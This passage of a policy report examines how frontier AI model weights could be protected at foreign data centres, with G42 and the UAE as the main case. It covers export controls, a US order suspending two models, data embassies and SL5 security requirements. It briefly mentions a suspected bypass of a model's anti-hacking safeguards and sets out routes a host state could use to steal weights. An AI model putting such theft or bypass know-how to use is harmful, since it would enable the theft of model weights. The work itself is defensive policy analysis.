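Everyone in the UAE other than G42 and the government still needs a license or a place on the list, according to the headline of Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Just Security's description of near-unfettered access fits those two but not the whole country. Other state-owned companies and government contractors are not exempt, though BIS plans to review applications involving MGX, the Emirati investment fund, favorably.

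The department argued that the UAE had earned this treatment by becoming a formal defense partner in 2024, supporting the United States against Iran and building its own system for controlling sensitive exports. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to work with local authorities. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

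There are two decent arguments for that. American companies can now equip their own data halls in the UAE, including with security equipment such as thermal cameras, without waiting for licenses, so they have less reason to depend on a local partner's equipment. The April deadline also gives G42 a strong incentive to keep its reported promise to become an American company, which would bring closer oversight.

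Still, the government gave up a lot. BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year for all kinds of goods, and officials learn from each one who is buying what and for which site. Just Security says that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to the earlier shipments, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. The rule sets no security terms for weights.

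The exemption for government agencies matters more for weight theft than the public debate suggests. The agencies best placed to enter a site in Abu Dhabi, including the armed forces, can now import without a license the chips needed to run a stolen model. BIS can still require a license for particular military and intelligence uses, but its officials would first have to know about the use.

Conditions of this sort have been short-lived. The government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule after four months, and the terms on G42's first license lasted less than eight months. A data center operates for well over a decade, so a host that dislikes a condition can reasonably hope to outwait it, and a developer planning a site can't assume that the American government will still be checking compliance in 2030.

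### The order to Anthropic

The government can act much faster on a developer directly. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

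The government imposed the controls because it believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, a concern unrelated to foreign data centers. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. On June 26 the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and tell the government about malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again.

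Because the letter was addressed to the company, it applied wherever the servers were. The company would have had to shut down a copy in Abu Dhabi along with the copies in Virginia. American power over access to a model therefore comes from authority over the developer rather than from the location of the servers, which supports the operator view on this point. But that power depends on the developer still controlling the machines. It can't stop a thief from using a copy they already have, and a host that had seized a running site could ignore the letter.

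The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's reading of its powers novel. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that using software remotely wasn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

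Sending a weight file to another country looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a foreigner's question does. The department could probably use the same kind of letter to stop a developer from moving a particular model to a particular country, without reviving the Diffusion Rule. This would quickly put the selective view into effect, but officials would have to know about the move beforehand.

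### Data embassies

Some legal arrangements try to protect the site itself. The table puts the same questions to three of them.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What follows a breach | Would anyone notice a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data embassy under a treaty | The state that owns the data | A diplomatic dispute, or an international court if both states accept one | Perhaps, because officials have no routine excuse to enter |
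| Contractual assurances from a local partner | The foreign company and its auditors | Arbitration, damages or the end of the partnership | Probably not, unless an audit coincides with the theft |
| American operator in a foreign-owned hall | The operator, and American officials through it | The operator can shut the site down | Depends on the operator's monitoring |

A data embassy is a server room in one country that enjoys legal protections similar to an embassy's. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, wanted copies of its essential government records somewhere an invader couldn't reach. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it now keeps them in a data center run by the Luxembourg government. Luxembourg officials can't enter the Estonian room without Estonia's permission. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

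Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would offer something broader. It describes three kinds of data center: one for a foreign government's own use, one for operators that have an agreement with a foreign government, and one for ordinary customers who want a foreign country's law to govern their data. The second and third could suit an AI developer. But the law would be a weaker promise than a treaty, because the king could change it by decree.

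Immunity would help most against the lawful methods described earlier, such as secret warrants and orders to local staff. It would also remove the host's best pretext for entering, because an unannounced electrical safety inspection would be a breach if inspectors needed the home state's permission. The developer would still need a way to admit firefighters in an emergency, and a host could exploit that.

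The protection belongs to a state, though, and Estonia's agreement covers government data. To protect a company's weights this way, the home state would have to take responsibility for the server room and be willing to quarrel with the host over it. Estonia also chose a fellow EU and NATO member with little reason to spy on it. A data embassy in a country the developer distrusts would face much more pressure.

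Embassies show the limits of legal protection. The Vienna Convention of 1961 forbids a host country to enter an embassy without consent, but the Soviet Union still bugged the new American embassy in Moscow. In 1979, Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran, and their government later approved. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States the next year, but by then the occupiers had the embassy's papers, including shredded ones that they pieced back together and published. A court ruling could not make those papers secret again, and the same would be true of stolen weights.

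States mostly respect embassies because they have embassies of their own to lose. When the Americans found the bugs in their Moscow embassy, they kept the Soviets from moving fully into their new building in Washington for years. The UAE has a comparable stake in the United States because it promised in the 2025 deal to fund data centers there at least as large as those in the UAE. The American government could threaten that investment, although that would frighten other foreign investors.

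### Promises from a local partner

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with what the companies called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it binds the two companies, which developed it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 promised to follow American trade and security rules, in addition to the limits on surveillance and technology sharing described earlier.

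Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Arbitration is useful because most countries, including the UAE, have agreed to enforce arbitration awards. But an arbitrator can only order G42 to pay money, and G42's owners are wealthy. Microsoft would also first have to prove what had happened, using evidence from a country whose security services might be responsible.

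Microsoft also has mixed motives as an enforcer. Smith took a seat on G42's board, which lets him ask questions that an outsider couldn't, but Microsoft's investment gives it a financial reason not to accuse G42 in public. American officials can push Microsoft to act, but they aren't parties to the contract.

An agreement between governments would be stronger than a contract with G42. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS could have made a local operator's approval depend on such an agreement. If either government had cancelled it, the operator could have lost its approval and its supply of new chips. That risk would have given the host government a reason to restrain its own agencies as well as its companies, which the contract can't do.

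### American operators in foreign halls

The American government has more power over American companies than over foreign ones. It can demand an operator's records wherever they are kept, and people who deliberately violate export law can face up to 20 years in prison. OpenAI and Oracle would therefore have strong reasons to make sure Stargate UAE complies with US rules.

However, these penalties fall on the operator, which would be the victim if the host stole the weights. Fear of punishment may make an operator careful, but it may also discourage the operator from reporting an incident that could lose it permission to work abroad. The Diffusion Rule gave companies 30 days to report chips stolen or tampered with in transit, but set no equivalent deadline for stolen weights. Listed companies must tell American investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding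 that it is material. The attorney general can delay that disclosure for national security reasons, which would surely apply to the theft of a frontier model.

American involvement in a data center can also expose foreign developers to US inspections. If a Chinese developer rents American chips in Malaysia, BIS officers may have the right to visit the data center and check the machines. The United States regards such visits as protection against smuggling, but the developer would have to treat them as a foreign government's access to its weights. A French developer on an Emirati-funded campus in France is better off, because French police and courts can enforce its contract with the owner.

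### Finding out, and acting on it

All of these arrangements work partly by deterrence, which depends on the size of the penalty and the chances that a theft is discovered and punished. Suppose a host would lose $20 billion if the United States cut off its chips and models. If it thinks a theft has a 10 percent chance of discovery, and that Washington would respond to one discovery in four, its expected loss is $500 million. That is more than Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, but a government might accept it to get a much better model. Doubling the chance of discovery would deter as much as doubling the penalty, and is probably easier than persuading a president to punish an ally.

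The home state would most likely learn of a theft through its own spies, as it reportedly did when G42's technology reached Huawei. Officials may then be unable to show their evidence to a court or arbitrator without exposing a secret source.

Leverage over a host falls once the chips arrive. A host cut off from spare parts can keep using the chips it has, and a cluster that loses half a percent of its accelerators each month would still have 89 percent of them after two years. Delivering chips in batches, each dependent on a clean inspection, would preserve more leverage than a blanket exemption. The November 2025 licenses could have worked this way.

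The other obstacle is that courts, arbitrators and allies all want proof, and a careful thief leaves little. A developer that holds the keys at home can shut the site down on suspicion alone, and contracts can make that easier. The lease could require the landlord to report every unexplained entry or power failure within an hour, and let the developer stop work without owing rent or damages while it investigates. Without such a clause, every false alarm could lead to a dispute over millions of dollars, and managers would learn to ignore the alarms.

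## Whether the highest security levels can be reached abroad

A good lease makes it easier to respond to an alarm, but no contract will make a foreign site more secure than the best site its developer knows how to build. In 2026, that best site would probably reach about SL3.

### What developers can protect at home

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the models that companies use internally, frontier developers' security is broadly equivalent to SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of them were still finishing SL2. A few of their measures go beyond SL3. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outbound traffic, though not with the hardware limits that SL4 requires.

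The same essay lists security lapses, including one in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident is relevant because a foreign site depends heavily on contractors.

Anthropic publishes more about its security than its rivals do. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap describes the weights as highly protected against "most attackers", and the company plans to finish most of a long list of improvements by July 2027. It built a prototype of how its work would run on a network cut off from the outside, but did not focus on comparable physical security. It added the physical security of data centers to its goals only in October 2026, because it is now building its own data centers. Physical protection matters most at a foreign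 site, and Anthropic is still at an early stage with it at home.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So the company apparently doesn't think its present security is good enough for its next model, even in the United States.

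Developers have planned little for attacks by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a comparison of company policies, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect against states, and that it didn't seem on track to do so. Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4. Anthropic's later recommendations for the whole industry name SL4 and ask companies to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A site that met this standard would also have to be secure against its landlord's chairman, who in G42's case is the UAE's national security adviser.

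The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, is part of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. On its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says it expects that, without a special effort, SL5 will arrive only after AI can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027.

The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 because several parts of SL5 take years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the shielded buildings, the right chips and a vetted workforce already exist. IAPS likewise warns that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some have to be. This is a problem for the sites now under construction in the Gulf, since nobody designed them for SL5.

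### Standards a buyer could ask for

A landlord abroad can usually show a developer some security certificates. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most common standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and found that they weren't designed for AI training. Outside classified settings, they rarely recommend adequate protection against leaking radio emissions. The review looked only at sites with one owner and one tenant, which is the simplest case, so the standards probably leave more gaps in a leased hall abroad than the review lists.

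The American government has started on a better standard, but the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for public comment until September 25, doesn't cover the building or its staff. A developer renting in Abu Dhabi therefore has no finished American standard for a whole AI data center to write into its lease.

The SL5 draft comes closest to covering the whole site. It lists additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls, and about 100 people helped with the technical work, including engineers from frontier developers and from companies that rent out data center space. But it is only version 0.1 and covers only the parts that take longest to prepare.

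### Sorting the SL5 requirements

The table sorts the draft's main requirements, and four kinds of government help, by how much they depend on location. The sorting is this report's, since Thiergart and colleagues don't grade their controls by country. The draft doesn't require the government help. A company can vet its own staff, approve its own building and use commercially available encryptors. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting and approval are good enough, and they suggest that NSA-certified encryptors may be preferable where the government cooperates.

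| How it travels | Measure | What a foreign location changes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds anywhere | Accelerators in the weight enclave run only signed code | Nothing |
| Holds anywhere | Hardware caps the data leaving the enclave | Nothing for hackers, but a host can carry out a drive |
| Holds anywhere | Accelerators encrypt the traffic between them | Little |
| Harder abroad | Shielded rooms without windows or gaps | Local builders, and materials that pass through customs |
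| Harder abroad | Alarmed, hardened conduit for enclave cables outside the room | The conduit may cross the landlord's ground |
| Harder abroad | Guards who reach an alarm within five minutes | The guards are under the host's law |
| Harder abroad | Inspection of suppliers and hardware | The landlord has to allow it |
| Harder abroad | Two vetted people in the room, and escorts for everyone else | Visas, and records in several countries |
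| Not required, and needs a friendly government | Background checks as good as a security clearance | The home state can't easily investigate foreigners |
| Not required, and needs a friendly government | Government approval of the building | The home state needs permission to inspect |
| Not required, and needs a friendly government | Encryptors certified by the NSA | The NSA has to accept them in a building the host can enter |
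| Not required, and needs a friendly government | Warnings about spies | The host's own service may be the one spying |

Most commercial sites can't meet the draft SL5 requirements, whether they are in Texas or Abu Dhabi, because they serve customers. Under the draft, an SL5 network has no connection to any outside network and contains nothing the public can reach. It is for developing models, training them and using them internally. Stargate UAE therefore couldn't be an SL5 site under the draft while it answers customers' questions. SL5 abroad makes sense only for much smaller and more unusual sites.

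The alarm response requirement is the best example of a rule that means something different abroad. The five-minute limit comes from American rules for rooms where secret material is kept outside locked containers. If the material is locked in approved containers, the limit is 15 minutes, which is also the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights in a running accelerator are always readable, so they resemble unlocked material.

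A response force driving through a city can cover perhaps five kilometers in five minutes. Keeping six guards on duty around the clock takes about 30 people, which costs little compared with the chips. But a foreign company can rarely employ armed guards with the power to stop a police officer, so the response force abroad is usually the local police. If the intruder works for the host government, the police who respond to the alarm work for the same government.

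For secrecy, an automatic wipe of the memory is better than guards, who have to arrive and then persuade the other side to back down. The wipe has to work on battery power with every cable cut, and it shouldn't rely on staff. When an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, the crew left some secret material intact, despite spending their last minutes in the air trying to destroy the equipment.

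Monitoring the room from the home state is also hard, because the draft bans wireless devices, and the cameras and microphones used for video calls, from the rooms that hold the weights. The developer could put cameras outside the doors and simple motion sensors inside. Its staff at home would know that someone had entered, but they couldn't easily see what a technician was doing at a rack.

The shielding around the racks that hold the weights has to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One badly fitted seam can make it fall short, so the developer has to trust the people who install and test it. However, Thiergart and colleagues let developers choose which of the American construction rules to apply according to the threat. A foreign site with no researchers has few conversations to overhear, so it could probably do without the soundproofing.

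Escorts can miss malicious work if they don't understand what they are supervising. In 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems, while American "digital escorts" supervised them. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. A site in the Gulf would need escorts who have clean records and can tell a normal cooling pump repair from an abnormal one.

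Agreements between governments can solve some of the staffing problems. The United States has security agreements with many allies under which each side can accept the other's clearances. Japan or Britain could therefore vet its own technicians thoroughly, and the United States could rely on the result. This would go a long way toward answering the draft's open question about how to screen people who aren't American. It wouldn't help with screening a Nepali guard in Abu Dhabi, or in any country whose government is the threat.

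The home state would find it harder to approve a building abroad. It could send its own inspectors to an ally's territory, but it would hesitate to lend the site NSA-certified encryptors unless it controlled the room where they were kept.

The US government can still give developers some warnings about spies when their data centers are abroad. For example, the FBI can brief a developer's headquarters in California about a Chinese operation in Malaysia. But if the host government itself is planning a theft, the CIA may know and keep quiet to protect its source.

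### RAND's sealed data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a kind of site that could be better suited to building abroad than an ordinary campus. It would run finished models but not train them, and RAND designed it to meet SL5. Data passes between strictly separated parts of the system through one-way links called data diodes. A diode can be a fiber with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel backward whatever the software does. For the most important parts, engineers would use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component does exactly what its specification allows.

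Comer and Young (2026) reached a design of this type in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, by starting with what a state attacker must not be able to do, then cutting every nonessential feature. Their design has custom machines, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries, very few people on site, and users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside."

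Experts disagree about how soon anyone could build something like this. RAND thinks it is possible today with proven technology, and recommends detailed design and prototypes next. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, was more pessimistic a little earlier, writing in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He expected full-scale SL5 sites to need government ownership and tens of billions of dollars, with small inference sites as pilots. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some inference in isolated environments in the near future.

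These positions differ less than they seem to. Isolating a site that only runs a finished model is much easier than isolating thousands of researchers who change their code every day. Nevo and RAND both start with inference, and Anthropic seems to as well.

RAND recommends sealed sites for national security, emergency response and pilots. Some of those users are abroad, so it matters which parts of the design would still work if the host were hostile or under pressure from someone else.

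The fixed software and the separation between parts still work well abroad because the developer settles both before shipping anything. The diodes also work well against hackers in third countries. But a diode limits the direction of data and not its volume, so the outgoing one still needs a bandwidth cap, and someone with access to the room could lay a second fiber beside it. The proofs show that a design is correct but don't cover tampering, so the developer has to make sure that the device in the rack matches the design after it passes through the host's customs.

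Having few people on site leaves fewer insiders for an attacker to recruit but also fewer witnesses, so the room's security depends on its sensors. In Texas, the sheriff will respond to a broken seal, but in a hostile country there may be nobody the developer trusts to respond.

Tolerance for interruptions is the most useful feature for a site abroad. False alarms are expensive at an ordinary commercial site, but a site whose users can wait a few days can wipe its memory at every suspicious power cut. The host could still shut down the service at any time, but doing so wouldn't give it the weights.

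Sealing the racks for their whole working life would take this further. If half a percent of the accelerators failed each month and nobody replaced them, the developer would lose about 17 percent of its capacity over three years, but no technician would ever need to open a rack. Any opening could then be treated as an attack, so the alarm could erase everything without waiting for a person to decide.

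Deciding where to keep the encryption key is harder at a site without ordinary networking. A courier could deliver it once to a tamper-proof module inside the sealed rack. Forged attestations would then be useless to the host, because there would be no server at home to fool. But the home state could no longer cut the site off by withholding the key, and the security of the weights would depend on the module erasing itself when attacked. No published work has tested such a rack against a well-funded attacker (see the earlier section on hardware), and a host would have years to try to break in.

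A sealed site can be small enough to put in unusual places. By the rough figures used earlier for a 2-terabyte model, two racks with 144 accelerators in total would draw roughly 300 kilowatts and could run nine copies, enough for about 1,500 AI agents working around the clock. Together the agents would produce around 180 kilobytes of text a second. If the cap on outbound data were set at that rate, a thief who took over the whole link would need about four months to send out the weights, or one month after compressing them to a quarter of their size.

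### Secure sites on foreign soil

Governments have long kept secrets in other countries, and their experience is a better guide than the history of commercial data centers.

Embassies are the most familiar case, and the home state supplies their guards. After the Soviet Union bugged its Moscow embassy, the United States required cleared American workers for the secret parts of new embassies and shipped in materials under guard. These measures are expensive. The embassy in Beijing, which opened in 2008, cost about $434 million, and the one in London about $1 billion, though most of that money paid for ordinary offices and protection against bombs.

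Host governments can also recruit guards sent from the home state. In the mid-1980s Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the Moscow embassy, began an affair with a Soviet woman who worked there, and the KGB used it to recruit him. A court-martial convicted him of espionage in 1987. Bringing in cleared Americans therefore removes much of the host's hold over the staff, but they still live in the host country, where its intelligence service can reach them through their personal relationships.

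At joint intelligence stations, the host country shares the site. Pine Gap, an American and Australian satellite station in the Australian desert, operates under a 1966 treaty with staff from both countries. Two breaches are publicly known. In the 1970s an American, Christopher Boyce, sold the Soviet Union secrets about satellites of the kind that Pine Gap controls, but he took them from his employer's office in California. In 2005 four Christian pacifists cut through the fences and photographed the site before the police arrested them. Neither breach was committed by the Australian government, and the station has operated for more than 50 years.

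Less dependable hosts have interrupted or ended American intelligence work. Turkey, a NATO ally, suspended it at its bases in 1975 after Congress stopped arms sales over the invasion of Cyprus, and didn't let it resume until 1978. The United States also had listening posts in northern Iran, near the Soviet border, under an agreement with the Shah, and lost them in the 1979 revolution a few weeks after he left.

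Military bases offer more guards and more space. A 1951 treaty lets NATO forces police the bases they occupy in one another's countries, and the Pentagon has long run data centers for its forces on bases abroad. It is careful about who builds its facilities, even in friendly countries. In 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that only cleared American companies would build a new US Army intelligence center in Wiesbaden, with materials shipped from the United States. The Army budgeted $124 million for it. By the Carnegie paper's figures, a commercial AI site of 100 megawatts is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, so a secure building would add little to the total cost, but staff and legal rights are much harder to obtain.

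The closest parallel to frontier weights on an overseas base may be the American nuclear bombs that, by most outside accounts, are stored in several European countries. American troops keep custody of the bombs, and nobody can arm them without codes that the American government controls. Storing encrypted weights abroad while keeping the decryption key in the United States follows the same idea.

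None of the US nuclear bombs stored in Europe is known to have gone missing, but the security record of the bases is mixed. An internal US Air Force review in 2008 found that most of the European sites needed significant extra resources to meet the Pentagon's security standards. In 2010 Belgian peace activists walked around the Kleine Brogel base for about an hour before anyone stopped them. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to the Incirlik base, where many of the bombs are thought to be, and arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans ran the base on generators for about a week.

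Weights are worse suited to this arrangement than bombs are. A bomb can serve as a deterrent while locked in a vault for decades, but weights have to be unlocked to be used. A missing bomb would also be noticed at the next count, whereas copying weights leaves the original file in place.

### Answers by level and by site

| | Allied military base | Commercial site in an allied country | Site run by a state-linked host company |
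|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but SL3 doesn't cover the host |
| SL4 | Probably, once developers reach it at home | Probably against other states, doubtful against the host's own service | Perhaps against other states, no against the host |
| SL5 | Perhaps, for a small sealed site | Only if governments take over its security | No |

**SL3** is achievable in all three places, because the measures against criminals and individual insiders work much the same everywhere: limited accounts, two-person approval, traffic caps and a hall that other tenants can't enter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 among the twelve developers that have published a safety policy for frontier models, so G42 has at least made public promises. But a site can meet SL3 and still be unprotected against the government that controls it. A developer that quotes the level for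 a Gulf campus should say which attackers it means.

**SL4** also requires defending against the routine operations of leading intelligence services. An allied base already has guards, cleared staff and legal protection, and its remaining weaknesses are mostly the digital ones the developer also has at home. A commercial site in Japan or Norway could come close if the developer occupied the whole building, chose the builders and relied on the local government for vetting.

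That site would still be exposed to the local government's intelligence service. Irregular notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available, but a visitor who can open the server can defeat today's versions cheaply. An ally is unlikely to try this, but a developer can't count an ally's good intentions toward a security level.

Whether a site with a state-linked host company can reach the highest security levels depends on the attacker. The UAE might do a good job of keeping Chinese spies out of Stargate UAE if it wants to, but it could also let them in or steal the weights itself. A security level meant to hold against leading states can't depend on the goodwill of the state that owns the building. IAPS, which thinks sites outside the West will be especially vulnerable, would probably agree. People who judge a site by its operator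 would answer that an American company runs the machines and that the UAE isn't as good at hacking as China or the United States, but a host with physical access doesn't need to be good at hacking.

Domestic sites may reach SL5 around 2028 or 2029 if developers start the slow parts now. A small sealed site on an allied base might reach it soon after, because it could use the base's guards and legal status and wouldn't need a new campus. The site could still fail if the racks don't pass a serious test against physical attack, or if the host turns against the home state, as Turkey did. In the second case, the home state would probably lose the site but not the weights, provided the erasure worked.

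Training a frontier model at SL5 abroad looks much less likely, because it needs a far larger site and frequent changes to the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that protecting research secrets from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, separate supply chains and years of preparation. If so, a developer would have to duplicate all of that in a second country.

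Whether a commercial site in an allied country can reach the highest security levels depends on help that only governments can give. A company could follow the draft by vetting its own staff and approving its own building, but that is unlikely to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The home state would have to take over the vetting and approval, and the host would have to agree by treaty to keep its own agencies out. The site would then effectively be a base of the home state, an arrangement no landlord offers today.

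A developer could not reach SL5 at a site run by a state-linked company, however much it spent. The SL5 draft assumes that the defender controls its own building and can call for help, but at such a site the host would control both the building and the response. If the US government wanted its most capable model in Abu Dhabi, two sealed racks inside the American embassy would be much safer than a data hall on G42's campus.

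An SL5 network can include remote offices, so diplomats or officers abroad could use a model from a shielded terminal room while its weights stay in the United States. The signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach Virginia and come back, which matters little to someone waiting for a report. This arrangement relies on long-distance encrypted links, which Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure anyone can fully secure against states, and on cables that an enemy could cut. A sealed site abroad is worth its risks mainly for users who have to keep working after the cables are cut.
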